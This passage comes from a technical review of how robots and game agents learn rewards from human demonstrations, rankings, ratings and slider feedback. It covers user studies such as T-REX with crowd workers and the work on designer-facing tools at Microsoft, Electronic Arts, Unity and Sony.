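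Twelve people then tried the method in simulation. The reset improved the learned reward, and so did telling participants which feature the robot was unsure about. This explanation also made the questions easier to answer, although some participants disliked having to focus on one feature. However, the researchers chose the example movements and gave the software the correct list of neglected features, so the study did not test whether the method can find the flaws in a novice's own demonstration.

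*CRED* (2026) also changes how the robot picks its questions. Participants answered only six questions per task, and found them easier to judge and less mentally demanding than questions from the comparison methods.

### Better demonstrations from beginners

Other researchers try to get better demonstrations. In *Hand2Robot* (2026), people perform the task with their own hands, and software converts their movements into the robot's. In one test, participants who had never used the alternative controllers practised for 15 minutes and then gave 20 demonstrations with each interface. The researchers trained a separate policy on each set and concluded that software should do the conversion so that lay users need not learn to operate a robot. A separate group, aged 55 to 87, demonstrated picking up and placing tomatoes, one of them in a home kitchen. This method helps someone who can do the task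 but cannot operate the robot, so it would not help the beginner at Lunar Lander, who has no way to land a spacecraft by hand.

The user could also practise. *Training Humans to Teach Robots* (2026) reports a study of 20 novices in which robots learned more reliably from trained novices than from untrained ones, even when the trained group demonstrated without guidance. The benefit lasted for at least two months. Practice at completing the task may not be enough, though, because in the paper's simulations, sets containing only successful demonstrations produced policies of very different quality.

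## How accurately do people rank episodes, and how much does the screen matter?

A trained novice may play better episodes, but she still has to rank them correctly. In most tests of T-REX, TROFI and LEOPARD, researchers used a known score to rank the episodes. A person comparing two replays can misjudge them, lose concentration or care about something the score leaves out. Several studies have measured how often people's answers differ from the score, and whether asking in a different way helps.

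### Crowd workers and eight Atari games

*Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* includes a test in which workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, compared episodes of eight Atari games without playing the games themselves. The 12 episodes for each game came from partly trained agents, and T-REX had already learned from the same episodes using a perfect ranking. Workers saw two videos side by side with a short description of the game's goal, and picked the better performance or answered "not sure".

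Brown and colleagues collected six answers for each pair and kept the most common one. They dropped a pair if the answers tied or if "not sure" was the most common, which left 54 to 59 of the 66 pairs in each game. T-REX learned a reward from these answers, and a new agent trained on that reward. As in the earlier tests, the scores come from the best of three training runs.

| Game | Pairs in agreement with the score | Best of the 12 episodes | T-REX, perfect ranking | T-REX, workers' answers |
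|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 88% | 32 | 221 | 253 |
| Space Invaders | 85% | 600 | 1,033 | 1,005 |
| Seaquest | 80% | 600 | 747 | 655 |
| Pong | 80% | −6 | −2 | −13 |
| Hero | 78% | 13,235 | 0 | 2.5 |
| Q*bert | 76% | 800 | 32,346 | 66,082 |
| Beam Rider | 63% | 1,332 | 3,336 | 3,457 |
| Enduro | 59% | 84 | 587 | 0.03 |

The agents beat the best episode in five games, compared with seven when the ranking was perfect. The two extra games were Pong and Enduro. The paper's text gives the workers' accuracy as 63% to 88%, but its results table gives 59% for Enduro.

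Accuracy alone does not explain which agents succeeded. The workers ranked 63% of the pairs correctly in Beam Rider, where the agent did very well, and 80% in Pong, where it did badly. This may be partly because agents can do well in some games with almost no help from a ranking. In Brown, Goo and Niekum's later test, agents rewarded simply for every time step beat the best demonstration in Beam Rider, Breakout and Q*bert. These games account for three of the five successes, so those three are weak evidence of how well the workers judged.

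Seaquest and Enduro are better tests, because an agent rewarded only for lasting longer scores almost nothing in either. The workers' answers were good enough for the agent to narrowly beat the best episode in Seaquest, but the agent failed completely in Enduro.

In Enduro, the workers seem more likely to have often agreed on the wrong episode than to have just guessed. If all six people had chosen at random, at least a fifth of the pairs would have ended in a tie or with "not sure" as the top answer, but only 8 of the 66 pairs dropped out. If the workers did often agree on the wrong episode, more votes would not have helped.

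Brown and colleagues expected the workers' accuracy to be a lower limit on what people can do. The workers had not produced the episodes, and some may have clicked at random to finish quickly.

### Why some wrong answers do more harm than others

In the simulated hopper test, T-REX tolerated having about 15% of pairs ranked wrongly. Of the eight groups of answers from Mechanical Turk, only the one for Breakout had a lower error rate.

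The simulated mistakes were also mild, because swapping neighbouring episodes mostly reverses pairs of similar quality. A bored or confused person can also get an obvious pair wrong.

Cao, Rogel-García and colleagues (2025) tested this harsher kind of mistake in *Residual Reward Models*. A simulated judge compared clips of a robot arm learning to press a button, and the software reversed a fixed share of the answers, whether the comparison was easy or hard. An agent trained on the true reward succeeded every time. An agent trained by a standard method for learning from comparisons succeeded in 16% of attempts with 10% of the answers reversed, and in 2.3% with 15% reversed.

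The researchers also tried a judge who answers according to the Bradley-Terry probabilities and so errs mostly on close pairs. With this judge, a standard method succeeded in 72% of attempts. The two tests used different methods and lengths of training, so the figures are not directly comparable, but the fitting rule is a reason to expect such a difference.

In the driving game, the model gave a probability of 0.731 that A would be ranked above B and 0.982 that A would be ranked above C. Unexpected answers change the scores most, so a correct answer about A and C has a strength of only 0.018, and a wrong one 0.982. At those scores, about 55 correct answers balance one wrong answer about this obvious pair. For the closer pair, A and B, the strengths are 0.269 and 0.731, so three correct answers are enough.

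Cao and colleagues reduce the damage by giving the software a reward to start from. The full reward for a situation s and an action a is

r(s, a) = r⁰(s, a) + r′(s, a)

Here r⁰ is a rough reward that exists before any comparisons, and r′ is a correction that a neural network learns from them. The network's output stays between −1 and 1. Training adjusts only the correction, so a few wrong answers cannot erase the information in r⁰.

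| Starting reward | Success with 10% reversed | Success with 15% reversed |
|---|---|---|
| None (standard method) | 16.0% | 2.3% |
| Formula written by the researchers | 98.8% | 46.0% |
| Code written by a language model | 91.3% | 48.7% |
| Reward learned from 50 demonstrations | 46.5% | 28.8% |

The starting reward can be crude. The researchers' formula measured only the distances from the robot's hand to the object and from the object to its goal. When they reversed the formula's sign, the robot still learned to press the button, because the network learned to undo the reversal. On a door-unlocking task, however, the robot learned more slowly with the reversed formula than with no starting reward.

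A person who cannot program could have a language model write the formula, but she would still need to correct the result. For a two-legged walker, GPT-5 wrote a reward that gave a robot half of the maximum for standing still at the right height. The researchers had given GPT-5 the simulation's source code, which a lay user might not have.

### Mistakes and different opinions

The crowd workers' accuracy figures of 63% and 80% are the shares of pairs on which they agreed with the game's score. A disagreement counts as an error whether the worker saw both episodes clearly but valued something else or was not paying attention.

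Cao and colleagues asked five volunteers to compare clips of a robot arm learning to open a window, with a budget of 400 comparisons. Each volunteer read a description of the task and did a short practice round. The screen showed two clips side by side, and the volunteers chose one with the left or right arrow key. Above each clip was its total under the true reward, which the researchers meant as a tiebreaker for unclear cases.

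The researchers show a pair of clips in which the clip with the lower total score looks better, and report that most volunteers preferred the lower-scoring clip in such comparisons. Their explanation is that a movement can score well and still look clumsy or indirect to a person. They do not say how often these comparisons came up.

There are good reasons to treat the volunteers' choice of the lower-scoring clip as a real preference. They could see the totals, so they did not choose it for lack of information. The true reward for this task also depends only on how close the hand is to the handle and how far the window has moved, so a robot loses no reward for jerking the window open instead of moving it smoothly.

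But the volunteers may also have judged too early, because the clips covered 50 steps of a 500-step episode. A movement that looks indirect over 50 steps could put the arm in a better position for the next 50. Seeing the totals may also have shifted other answers towards the score, and the researchers did not run a version without the totals.

Kharyal and colleagues found a similar pattern when they asked people to rate a robot's attempts. Participants often gave different ratings to attempts with nearly the same return. The researchers see this as evidence that people have preferences the reward does not capture, but it could also mean that individuals rate inconsistently.

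One way to check how accurately people rank episodes is to ask them the same question twice. They are likely to change an answer that was a slip, but should repeat one that reflects a preference. Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2023), in *RLHF-Blender*, suggest having the software occasionally repeat a question or include one with a known answer. They also expect accuracy to vary with the task, the stage of training, the person's knowledge and how tiring the questions are, so a single test at the start might not be enough.

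Another way is to give people an exact rule, so there is less room for opinion. In *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kompatscher, Shi and colleagues (2025) told ten people who use reinforcement learning in their daily work to prefer whichever simulated hopper had moved further to the right, and to use height only if the two had moved roughly the same distance. When the participants compared two clips at a time, 12.8% of their answers were still wrong, judged against the task's true reward, which may differ slightly from the rule. Even so, specialists with clear instructions made almost as many errors as T-REX tolerated in the hopper test.

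### Ordering episodes by dragging

Comparing two clips at a time is simple but slow, and each answer contains at most one bit of information. Putting 12 episodes in order this way takes about 30 well-chosen questions. If users can see all 12 on one screen, they can arrange them directly, and the software can work out all 66 pairwise comparisons from that order.

RLHF-Blender is an open-source interface in which users rank episodes by dragging them into order. The researcher decides how many episodes appear at once. On the same screen, users can also rate an episode with a slider, select a moment where the agent went wrong and enter a better action, play a demonstration of their own, or paint over the parts of the picture that matter. The software converts all this feedback into a common format for fitting a reward.

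Metz and colleagues' interface covers more of a full session than HIPPO Gym, which has no ranking screen. However, they did not test it with users and said they had not yet fully evaluated the system. A researcher also has to set it up and connect it to each game.

Dragging episodes into order could have an advantage over separate questions about pairs. An order cannot contain circular answers, and a user who is unsure about two similar episodes will usually, at worst, swap them. T-REX worked well with the hopper despite mistakes like these. To put a crash above a good landing, she would have to drag it past everything in between. But separate questions can reveal that she is contradicting herself, which a finished order hides.

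### Ranking clusters of pictures

*Time-Efficient Reward Learning via Visually Assisted Cluster Ranking* (Zhang, Carroll and colleagues, 2022) presents CLRVis, a method that lets the user judge many situations at once. It maps 2,000 moments from the agent's practice, with one dot for each. Moments that look alike, or that the current reward scores alike, lie close together. The user hovers over a dot to see its picture, circles clusters of similar pictures, and types in the order of the clusters from worst to best.

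The software treats every picture in a better cluster as better than every picture in a worse one. Ranking four clusters of 20 pictures gives six pairs of clusters with 400 pairs of pictures each, or 2,400 comparisons. Many of these comparisons are nearly identical, so together they give much less information than 2,400 separate answers would.

Using simulated users, Zhang and colleagues estimated how much human time it takes to reach the same performance by ranking clusters in CLRVis and by comparing two pictures at a time. For a task with a two-jointed arm, the estimates were 1,330 seconds with CLRVis and 3,345 with pairwise comparison. For a two-legged robot that had to stand on its head, they were 1,800 and 12,489 seconds. To get these estimates, they timed a person ranking clusters for a few rounds and assumed that each ordinary comparison takes three seconds.

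A real person also used the method on two tasks, the arm and a swimming robot. The results were about as good as with the simulated user, or better. Three training runs per task are not enough to show how well other people would do, and the study did not test whether beginners can read such a map.

Judging single pictures also limits what the user can teach. A picture can show whether a robot is standing on its head, but not whether it is doing a backflip or whether a lander is coming down gently.

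The researchers tried asking people for the average value of each cluster instead of a ranking, but found this was hard for them. Ranking several clusters also worked better than comparing two at a time.

### Comparing groups of clips

Kompatscher and colleagues apply the same idea to short videos. Their interface arranges the agent's clips in a circular chart, with similar clips next to each other and larger groups towards the outside. Clicking a group loads its videos into one side of a second window. The user picks another group for the other side, moves or removes clips that do not belong, and chooses the better group. Coloured lines mark comparisons already made, and grey lines mark suggested comparisons that the software is uncertain about.

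The choice of comparisons matters a lot early in training. The researchers give the example of a robot that is meant to walk but mostly falls over. If the user only ranks standing above lying down, the robot will learn to stand still. She also needs to find a clip of it crawling forward and rank that above lying still. In the usual method, she has to wait for the software to show her such a clip.

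A choice between a group of four clips and a group of six could give 24 comparisons, one for each pair with a clip from each group. The researchers tried using every such pair, as Zhang and colleagues had done, but their agents often got stuck with mediocre behaviour. They now use only six pairs, enough to include every clip at least once.

The ten specialists used both the group interface and ordinary comparison of two clips, in varying order. They had 30 minutes of training and then gave feedback for 21 minutes with each tool.

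| Measure | Two clips at a time | Groups of clips |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons in 21 minutes | – | 86.7% more on average |
| Wrong comparisons | 12.8% | 10.8% |
| Average reward of the trained hopper | 648 | 1,043 |
| Participants' ratings | Easier to use | More efficient and more useful |

The 86.7% refers to pairs of clips. One choice between groups produces several pairs, so participants may have made fewer decisions with the group interface. The lower error rate is plausible because misperceiving one clip matters less when the user judges several together. However, each clip receives its group's ranking, so an outlier that the user fails to remove leads to a wrong comparison.

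The agents trained with the group interface did better in seven of the ten sessions, but the difference was not statistically significant. The participant who trained the best agent said that comparing two clips was quicker and less mentally demanding. Kompatscher and colleagues conclude that the group interface works best with fewer than 200 clips at a time, and that its users should be well trained and able to concentrate. A lay user who wants to teach one behaviour would first have to learn to read the chart.

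The paper's main result, a 69% improvement in the trained agents, comes from simulated users. They had access to each group's true average reward and spread their comparisons evenly from worst to best, which a real person would have to do by eye. When both methods used the same number of comparisons, the advantage over comparing two clips was no longer statistically significant.

The researchers also used the interface themselves to teach three new behaviours. A simulated hopper learned a double backflip from 1,032 comparisons, which took 34 minutes. Christiano and colleagues had needed 900 comparisons and just under an hour for a single backflip. A walker learned to do the splits in 40 minutes, and the two-legged runner learned to stand up in 35.

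### Ratings

With ratings, the user watches one attempt at a time and grades it. The grades imply a ranking with many ties. If a user sorts 100 attempts into five grades of 20, the grades give an order for 4,000 pairs of attempts. To rank the same 100 attempts without ties, she would have to compare at least 525 pairs.

The method by Kharyal and colleagues, called R4, learns from grades as follows. At each training step, the software picks one attempt from each grade and sorts these by their return under the learned reward. It then compares each attempt's position, counting from 0, with its grade. Suppose the attempts have grades 1, 2 and 0, but the software puts them in positions 0, 2 and 1. The loss is the average squared difference:

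((0 − 1)² + (2 − 2)² + (1 − 0)²) / 3 = 0.67

The loss is 0 when the positions match the grades. The software uses a smoothed form of sorting so that small changes in the reward also change the loss.

Eight people tested R4 by rating recorded clips of two simulated robots, an arm that reaches for a target and a one-legged hopper. Seven rated the arm and six rated the hopper, with 100 ratings for each task. They chose how many grades to use, ranging from 4 to 12. On a scale from 1 to 7, they rated the overall workload at 2.05 and their own success at 4.86.

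Agents trained with R4 learned faster and reached higher returns than agents trained with an earlier method on the same ratings. The R4 agents did only slightly worse than agents trained on simulated ratings. The study with people did not include ranking or pairwise comparison, so it does not show that rating is better than either. In the simulated tests, the number of ratings given to R4 equalled the number of comparisons given to the rival methods, but a person would have to watch twice as many clips to make the comparisons.

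Some participants assigned only one clip to one of the grades. R4 uses one clip from every grade at each training step, so it would use that clip every time. Misjudging it would therefore affect training far more than misjudging a clip in a large group. Dragging a few episodes into order avoids this risk because each episode has its own place.

### Sliders

A comparison shows which attempt is better but not by how much. Wilde, Bıyık and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback*, replaced the two buttons with a slider. The user moves it all the way towards one clip for a strong preference, or leaves it in the middle if she has none. The software interprets the position, ψ, as

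J(P) − J(Q) = ψβ

where J(P) and J(Q) are the returns of the two clips and ψ runs from −1 to 1. β is the difference at which this person pushes the slider to the end. People use sliders differently, so the software estimates β along with the reward.

Suppose a robot is serving a drink. Each unit of speed adds 1 to a clip's value for the user, and each unit of height subtracts an unknown amount b. In clip P, the robot moves two units faster than in clip Q but lifts the glass one unit higher, so P is worth 2 − b more to her than Q. If she only chooses P, the software can infer that b is less than 2. If she moves the slider halfway towards P and β is 2, then 2 − b = 1, so b is 1. Real answers are less exact, so the software treats 1 as the most likely value of b and allows for error.

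The researchers tested the slider in two online studies, with 18 and 14 people, who taught a robot arm to bring them a drink. Participants could have preferences about which drink it brought, how high and fast it moved, the position of a pan and whether the drink passed over the pan. They answered ten questions with each method, then watched the movement that best fitted the reward learned from their answers and said how well it matched their preferences.

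The rewards learned from the slider predicted the participants' answers to ten further questions significantly better than those learned from a choice between "A", "B" and "about equal". Those questions also used the slider, which may have given it an advantage. The participants did not rate the resulting movement significantly higher, and they found the slider slightly harder to use and no more expressive.

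The choice of questions seemed to matter more to the participants. They tended to rate the final movement higher when the software selected questions by information gain instead of at random (p ≈ 0.05). Wilde and colleagues estimate that a movement learned from selected questions was about twice as likely to get the better rating as one learned from random questions.

Sliders and group screens take more effort to use, whereas information-gain questions and questions with an explanation made answering easier in the robot studies described earlier. But a specialist had already defined a handful of features for those robots. A network that works from a game screen, like T-REX's, has no named features to mention in an explanation.

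### Who plays, who ranks and who judges the result

The user of a ranking tool plays the episodes, ranks them and decides whether the trained agent does what she wanted. None of these studies gave all three jobs to the same untrained people.

| Study | Who produced the attempts | Who judged them | How the researchers assessed the trained agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| T-REX with crowd workers | Partly trained agents | Crowd workers | Game score |
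| T-REX with novice players | Human novices | Nobody (ranked by score) | Game score |
| Cao and colleagues | Robot in training | Five volunteers | Task success |
| Kompatscher and colleagues | Robot in training | Ten specialists | True reward |
| Kharyal and colleagues | Trained agents | Eight participants | True reward |
| Wilde and colleagues | Motion-planning software | 18 and 14 participants | Ratings by the same participants |
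| Palan and colleagues | Participants and robot | 15 participants | Ratings by the same participants |

Palan and colleagues' test of DemPref came closest to having non-programmers rank episodes they had played themselves, but six of the 15 participants had experience in robotics, and no participant had to rank several of their own attempts.

Brown and colleagues tested novice play and human judgement separately, so their results do not show what would happen if novices played the episodes and people ranked them, combining the problems of both.

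According to a review of research from 2012 to 2024, cited by Kharyal and colleagues, researchers had tested fewer than half of the proposed preference-learning algorithms with people other than themselves.

A player might well rank her own episodes more accurately than a crowd worker, since she knows what she was trying to do. But that knowledge could also mislead her. She may rank a flight highly because she remembers a difficult recovery, while the software receives only the recording, which shows the lander wobbling and coming down hard.

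## How have game developers used demonstration and ranking?

Game designers play their studio's game well and know how its characters should behave, but they often depend on engineers to turn their ideas into code. Demonstration and ranking could let designers shape a character's behaviour themselves, and several companies have worked on ways to do this.

### What designers need

In *It's Unwieldy and It Takes a Lot of Time*, Jacob, Devlin and Hofmann (2020) interviewed 17 people who create opponents, teammates and other characters for games. Eleven worked at studios and six at industrial research labs. The studios mostly used hand-written rules, such as behaviour trees, which check a series of conditions to select a character's next action. Seven of the 17 stressed that the designer's control over a character is important. One designer could reorder the blocks in a behaviour tree but had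 to ask an engineer to write a new block or make a setting available.

Reinforcement learning replaced the rules but made changes slower. The labs could not speed up the commercial games they worked with, partly because the physics broke down at higher speeds. One engineer's agent collected five samples a second and needed a couple of million, so a single experiment ran for weeks. A designer at a lab waited days to see the result of each new idea.

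Winning is also a poor measure of how good a game character is. The enemies in a shooting game are often meant to lose, and players must be able to anticipate their moves. Two engineers said that opponents for novices were harder to design than opponents for experienced players. One participant warned from experience that characters that copy real players can pick up toxic behaviour.

### Microsoft's prototype

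After the interviews, Jacob and Devlin developed a prototype with Batu Aytemiz, a doctoral student interning at Microsoft. Microsoft Research's *Designer-centered reinforcement learning* describes the prototype, and *Acting with Style* (Aytemiz, Jacob and Devlin, 2021) explains how it would fit into a studio's work.

In their test, an agent has to get around two walls to reach a goal. Rewarding it for getting there quickly produces an agent that scrapes along the walls, which is efficient but looks wrong in a game. An engineer can add a penalty for being near a wall, but if the penalty is too large, the agent swings out too far. The researchers wanted a central path like the one a human player might take.

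The work is divided between two people:

1. The designer and an engineer agree on the task, and the engineer trains an agent to do it with an ordinary reward.
2. The designer sees two short clips of the agent side by side and picks the one closer to the desired style, or calls them even.
3. The software fits a style reward to these answers, using the method of Christiano and colleagues.
4. The agent continues training on the task reward and the style reward together, and produces new clips.

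After 50 comparisons, the agent kept far enough from the walls and still reached the goal in an acceptable time. Christiano and colleagues' simulated robots needed far more comparisons, but they also had to learn the task itself. Starting from a competent agent also shortens training, and designers can give the same agent several styles.

The researchers acted as the designer themselves and left a user study for later. They knew what the software could learn from a clip, and they chose a style simple enough to measure as the average distance from the nearest wall. They expect more complex games and styles to need more comparisons. The method still requires an engineer to write the task reward and train the first agent.

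### Keeping the style from displacing the task

At first, the researchers added the two rewards together, each with its own weight. When the style reward's weight was too high, the agent went to the spot farthest from the walls and stayed there, because this earned it more than reaching the goal.

They solved this with *potential-based reward shaping*, a method from Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*. Let Φ(s) be the style score of a situation s. Instead of receiving this score at every step, the agent receives the change in it when it moves from s to the next situation, s′:

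F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Suppose the discount factor γ is 1, and Φ is 1 in the open and 0 beside a wall or at the goal. An agent that starts beside a wall, moves into the open and waits there for 20 steps would collect 20 points from the unshaped style reward. With shaping, it gets 1 point for moving into the open, nothing for waiting and −1 for leaving to reach the goal. Its total is 0, the same as for an agent that follows the wall all the way.

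The same cancellation happens in any episode. Over T steps, the shaping rewards add up to

F₀ + γF₁ + … + γ^(T−1)F_(T−1) = γ^T Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

Only the Φ values of the first and last situations remain in the total. The agent cannot influence where it starts, and if the software sets Φ to zero at the end of every episode, the total is the same for every policy. The best policy for the task therefore stays the best after shaping. Individual steps can still give a positive reward, as *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out, so shaping can guide the agent while it learns.

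Ng, Harada and Russell also proved that no other reward for moving between situations offers this guarantee for every task. The guarantee holds even if Φ changes during training, according to *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026). This matters for the prototype because the software updates the style reward whenever the designer judges more clips.

### A minimum performance instead of a weight

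Shaping made it easier to find a good balance between the two rewards, but the designer still had to choose their ratio. A ratio of four parts style to one part task has no obvious meaning in a game. The researchers let the designer set the lowest task score she would accept instead. For example, if the agent loses one point per second, a minimum of −15 means it must reach the goal within 15 seconds.

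A scheduler then adjusts the weight of the style reward during training:

style weight = maximum weight × (current task reward − minimum) / (starting task reward − minimum)

In the experiments, the agent started with a task reward of 150. With a minimum task reward of 110, the style reward had half its maximum weight when the task reward had fallen to 130, and no weight at 110. The researchers tried five minimums from 110 to 150. In each case, the task reward ended at about the minimum, and lower minimums let the agent move farther from the walls. With a minimum of 150, the agent could not give up any task reward and stayed close to the walls.

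In an example from Aytemiz and colleagues, the designer of a racing game asks for the most reckless driving that still finishes the level in 30 seconds. Such a request is much closer to how a designer thinks, but it works only if the engineer has written a task reward in units the designer understands.

These results are hard to reconcile with the theorem. If scraping along the wall is the fastest route, it remains the best policy after shaping, and an agent trained for long enough should return to it. But the agent gave up task reward to avoid the walls. Training may have ended before the agent found the best policy.

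The researchers may also have used a slightly different formula. Microsoft Research describes the method as subtracting the previous step's style reward from the current one, and doesn't mention the discount factor γ. Without γ, the agent keeps a bonus of (1 − γ)Φ(s′) at every step. If γ is 0.99, this is 1% of the style reward, which could be enough to change the agent's route if the style weight is large. A designer who wants a lasting style needs some departure like this from exact shaping, because under the theorem exact shaping preserves the original behaviour as well as the original task.

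### Choosing one behaviour from players' recordings

In a later Microsoft project, described in *Aligning Agents like Large Language Models* (2024), Jelley, Cao and colleagues trained an agent in *Bleeding Edge*, a commercial online game for two teams of four. At the start of a match, players run for about ten seconds to one of three pads that launch them onto the main island. The researchers wanted an agent that always chose the same pad, seeing only the picture on the screen and acting only through the buttons and sticks of a controller.

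The agent first learned to imitate 9,875 hours of recorded play, after which it reached a pad in 56% of attempts. Imitating a further 300 selected runs, 100 for each pad, raised this to 89%. The agent still used all three pads, because imitation alone did not train it to favour the one the designer preferred.

The researchers then ranked the agent's own attempts, putting those that reached the preferred pad first, then those that reached another pad, then those that reached none. Within each group, faster attempts ranked higher. A reward fitted to about 100 comparisons agreed with more than 90% of the comparisons in a separate test set. The researchers used every pair in a ranked set as a comparison, so about 15 attempts provide 100 comparisons. After about a day of practice with the learned reward, the agent consistently ran to the left pad.

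Training the agent to use the right pad was harder, and it succeeded only about 40% of the time after the same amount of practice. Players start from one of four points, and only 1% of the agent's successful runs to the right pad started on the right. From that side, the agent almost never did what the reward favoured, so it had little to learn from. The researchers fixed this by having the agent imitate the top-scoring fifth of its recorded attempts before it practised.

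Jelley and colleagues used a written rule to produce the rankings, so they did not test whether a designer could supply them. They estimate that a person could label 100 comparisons in less than an hour. A studio would also need thousands of hours of recordings, which a game still in development does not have. The researchers suggest that a model trained on similar games might make up for the missing recordings.

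### Electronic Arts' tool for testing levels

Designers also need agents that test a level while they are still building it, because human testers can take days or weeks to report back. *Towards Informed Design and Validation Assistance in Computer Games Using Imitation Learning* (Sestini, Bergdahl and colleagues, 2022) lists six requirements for such a tool. It should learn from demonstrations, train almost immediately from a few examples, cope with small changes to the level, give the designer control, imitate different styles of play and require no knowledge of machine learning.

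The researchers chose DAgger, which needs no reward. The designer sets a goal, lists the objects the agent should notice and plays the level. The agent then tries the level. If the agent makes a mistake, she takes the controller and shows it what to do. Once she is satisfied, she can change the level and watch the agent try again without recording anything new. Electronic Arts' work with ranked recordings, *TROFI*, came later.

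The agent receives the direction and distance to the goal and to each listed object, along with a three-dimensional grid of its surroundings. The designer does not write code but still has to know which objects matter to the agent.

Sestini and colleagues compared this tool with two reinforcement learning agents. One had a simple reward for approaching the goal, and the other a carefully tuned reward that led it through a series of smaller goals. The tasks were to open a door with a button, follow a complicated route with a lift and a bridge, and cross an unfinished city.

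| Task | Method | Success | Training time | Success in a changed level | Distance from the demonstrated path |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Door | Imitation | 95% | 1 minute | 96% | 6.8 |
| Door | Simple reward | 91% | 5 hours | 90% | 8.4 |
| Door | Tuned reward | 95% | 4.5 hours | 90% | 8.1 |
| Complicated route | Imitation | 90% | 4 minutes | – | 7.7 |
| Complicated route | Simple reward | 0% | 18.2 hours | – | 28.1 |
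| Complicated route | Tuned reward | 92% | 13.6 hours | – | 9.5 |
| City | Imitation | 81% | 13 minutes | 78% | 46.1 |
| City | Simple reward | 0% | 16.5 hours | 0% | 80.2 |
| City | Tuned reward | 86% | 4.1 hours | 87% | 16.8 |

Training by imitation was much faster in every task, which matters to someone who changes a level many times a day. But in the city, the agent with the tuned reward did better on everything except training time. Sestini and colleagues call its advantage slight and say that a designer could not write such a reward. The success rates are close, but the imitating agent strayed almost three times as far from the demonstrated path, and following that path was part of the task.

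### What professional designers thought

Sestini and colleagues then surveyed 16 professional game and level designers, most of whom knew little about machine learning. After the designers saw examples and a video of the tool, about 81% found it useful to test a level automatically inside the editing software, and 93% thought that agents like these could help them check their work. Only 23.5% thought the method could completely replace scripted bots. Some of the published percentages don't match whole numbers of people out of 16, so they are best treated as approximate.

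Several designers had doubts. One wondered whether the method would work in games with more complicated rules. Another pointed out that people play very differently from bots. A third said busy level designers would avoid the tool because demonstrations take time, and that designers should not have to show an agent how to get around a car or recover from a mistake.

The designers also rated the importance of nine features on a scale from 1 to 7. Exploring beyond the demonstrations to find bugs came first, with an average of 6.81. Coping with variations and explaining failures both scored 6.50. Exact imitation (4.56) and control over the agent (4.18) came last, although the tool was built around them.

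Control was a common concern in the interviews by Jacob and colleagues, which seems to contradict this, but those interviews covered making characters as well as testing. The two jobs call for different behaviour. A testing agent that wanders off the intended route may find a hole in the level, but a character that does so in the finished game can spoil a scene.

### Unity's patent

The surveyed designers also wanted the tool to show them when they had given enough demonstrations (6.00). Juliani and Mattar (2022) describe a way to do this in a US patent, *Method and System for Interactive Imitation Learning in Video Games* (number 11,369,879). The system is meant for game creators "without coding abilities". The patent, filed in October 2019 and granted in June 2022, belongs to Unity, whose software many studios use to build games.

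The user first takes control of a character and plays a few examples of the behaviour she wants. The software estimates a reward from them by inverse reinforcement learning, then trains an agent on that reward and the examples. While the agent trains, the user watches it at high speed. She can slow the display down, rewind it and label what she sees as acceptable or unacceptable. If the unacceptable labels reach a threshold, the software pauses training, prompts her for more examples and estimates a new reward from all the examples. In one version, the software also checks for signs that the agent is departing from the demonstrated behaviour, and pauses training automatically if it finds them.

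This could save the user from recording hundreds of examples before she knows which ones the agent will need. But the labels play a smaller part than a ranking would. In the patent's claims, they determine when to ask for more examples, and the new reward comes from the examples alone. A user who can recognise a bad attempt but cannot play a better one would therefore get little help. The patent reports no experiments testing how well the system works.

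### Sony's coachable agents

In Microsoft's prototype, changing the style requires retraining the agent. But in *Coachable Agents for Interactive Gameplay*, Capobianco, van Seijen and colleagues (2026) trained agents whose style a user can change during play. They worked with two large commercial games, the racing game *Gran Turismo 7* and *Horizon Forbidden West*, in which the heroine fights animal-like machines.

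The agent's reward at each step is

r = r_task + θ₁r₁ + θ₂r₂ + … + θ_N r_N

where r₁ to r_N are rewards for different styles and θ₁ to θ_N are weights that the user sets. In *Horizon*, there are 18 weights, for such things as fighting at close range, laying traps, using a particular weapon or knocking parts off a machine. A negative weight discourages a style. In *Gran Turismo*, the user can ask the agent to save fuel or tyres, or to leave more room around other cars.

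The agent receives the weights as part of its observation, so a single policy can learn to respond to all of them. The software picks new weights at random for each practice fight in *Horizon*, usually with only one style active. It also calculates the reward each recorded step would have received under four other sets of weights, so the agent can learn about traps even from a fight with a spear. Without this recalculation, the agent won fewer fights and followed requests less closely. Training took about three days on one high-end graphics processor, while 100 other processes played the game to collect data.

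The researchers tested five trained agents in 57,000 fights against 19 kinds of machine. The style score below is the share of damage the agent did in the requested way or, for canisters, the share of canisters it removed from the machine. The researchers picked these five styles because the agent had a fairly low win rate or style score with them, and trained a specialist for each to see how much better it would do.

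| Requested style | Style score, coachable agent | Style score, specialist | Win rate, coachable agent | Win rate, specialist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close combat | 0.90 | 0.92 | 83% | 86% |
| Traps | 0.98 | 0.99 | 92% | 95% |
| One particular weapon | 1.00 | 1.00 | 88% | 91% |
| Electric shocks | 0.41 | 0.56 | 99% | 71% |
| Removing canisters | 0.37 | 0.34 | 96% | 65% |

The coachable agent lost little performance by learning many styles at once, and with shocks and canisters it won far more often than agents trained on a single style. When the researchers switched the requested weapon during a fight, the agent responded in 0.7 seconds on average. It won between 88% and 95% of its fights against three kinds of machine that it had never faced in training. It won 75% of its fights against a single Thunderjaw, one of the toughest machines, but only 23% against two.

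In *Gran Turismo*, the agent could drive up to 60% longer before a pit stop by saving fuel or tyres, but this made each lap two to three seconds slower. A user can choose any balance between speed and saving fuel or tyres.

Users cannot teach these agents a new style, however. The researchers wrote every style reward by hand, and some encouraged behaviour they did not intend. For example, the reward for removing parts also counted parts that the agent destroyed, so the agent learned to blow them off with explosives. A designer who preferred careful shots would need an engineer to change the formula and train the agent again. In principle, one of the style rewards could be learned from a designer's rankings, as in Microsoft's prototype, but Capobianco and colleagues did not try this. They also measured style from game data and did not ask players or designers whether the behaviour looked right.

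Capobianco and colleagues suggest that their method could in future be used to create better characters, automate testing and help players who find a game too difficult. Some learned characters have already appeared in commercial games. Jacob and colleagues cite the enemy creatures in *Source of Madness*, by the independent studio Carry Castle. They say the creatures were made with deep reinforcement learning and do not mention any demonstrations or rankings by designers.

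## Is it easier to state a goal or write an instruction instead?

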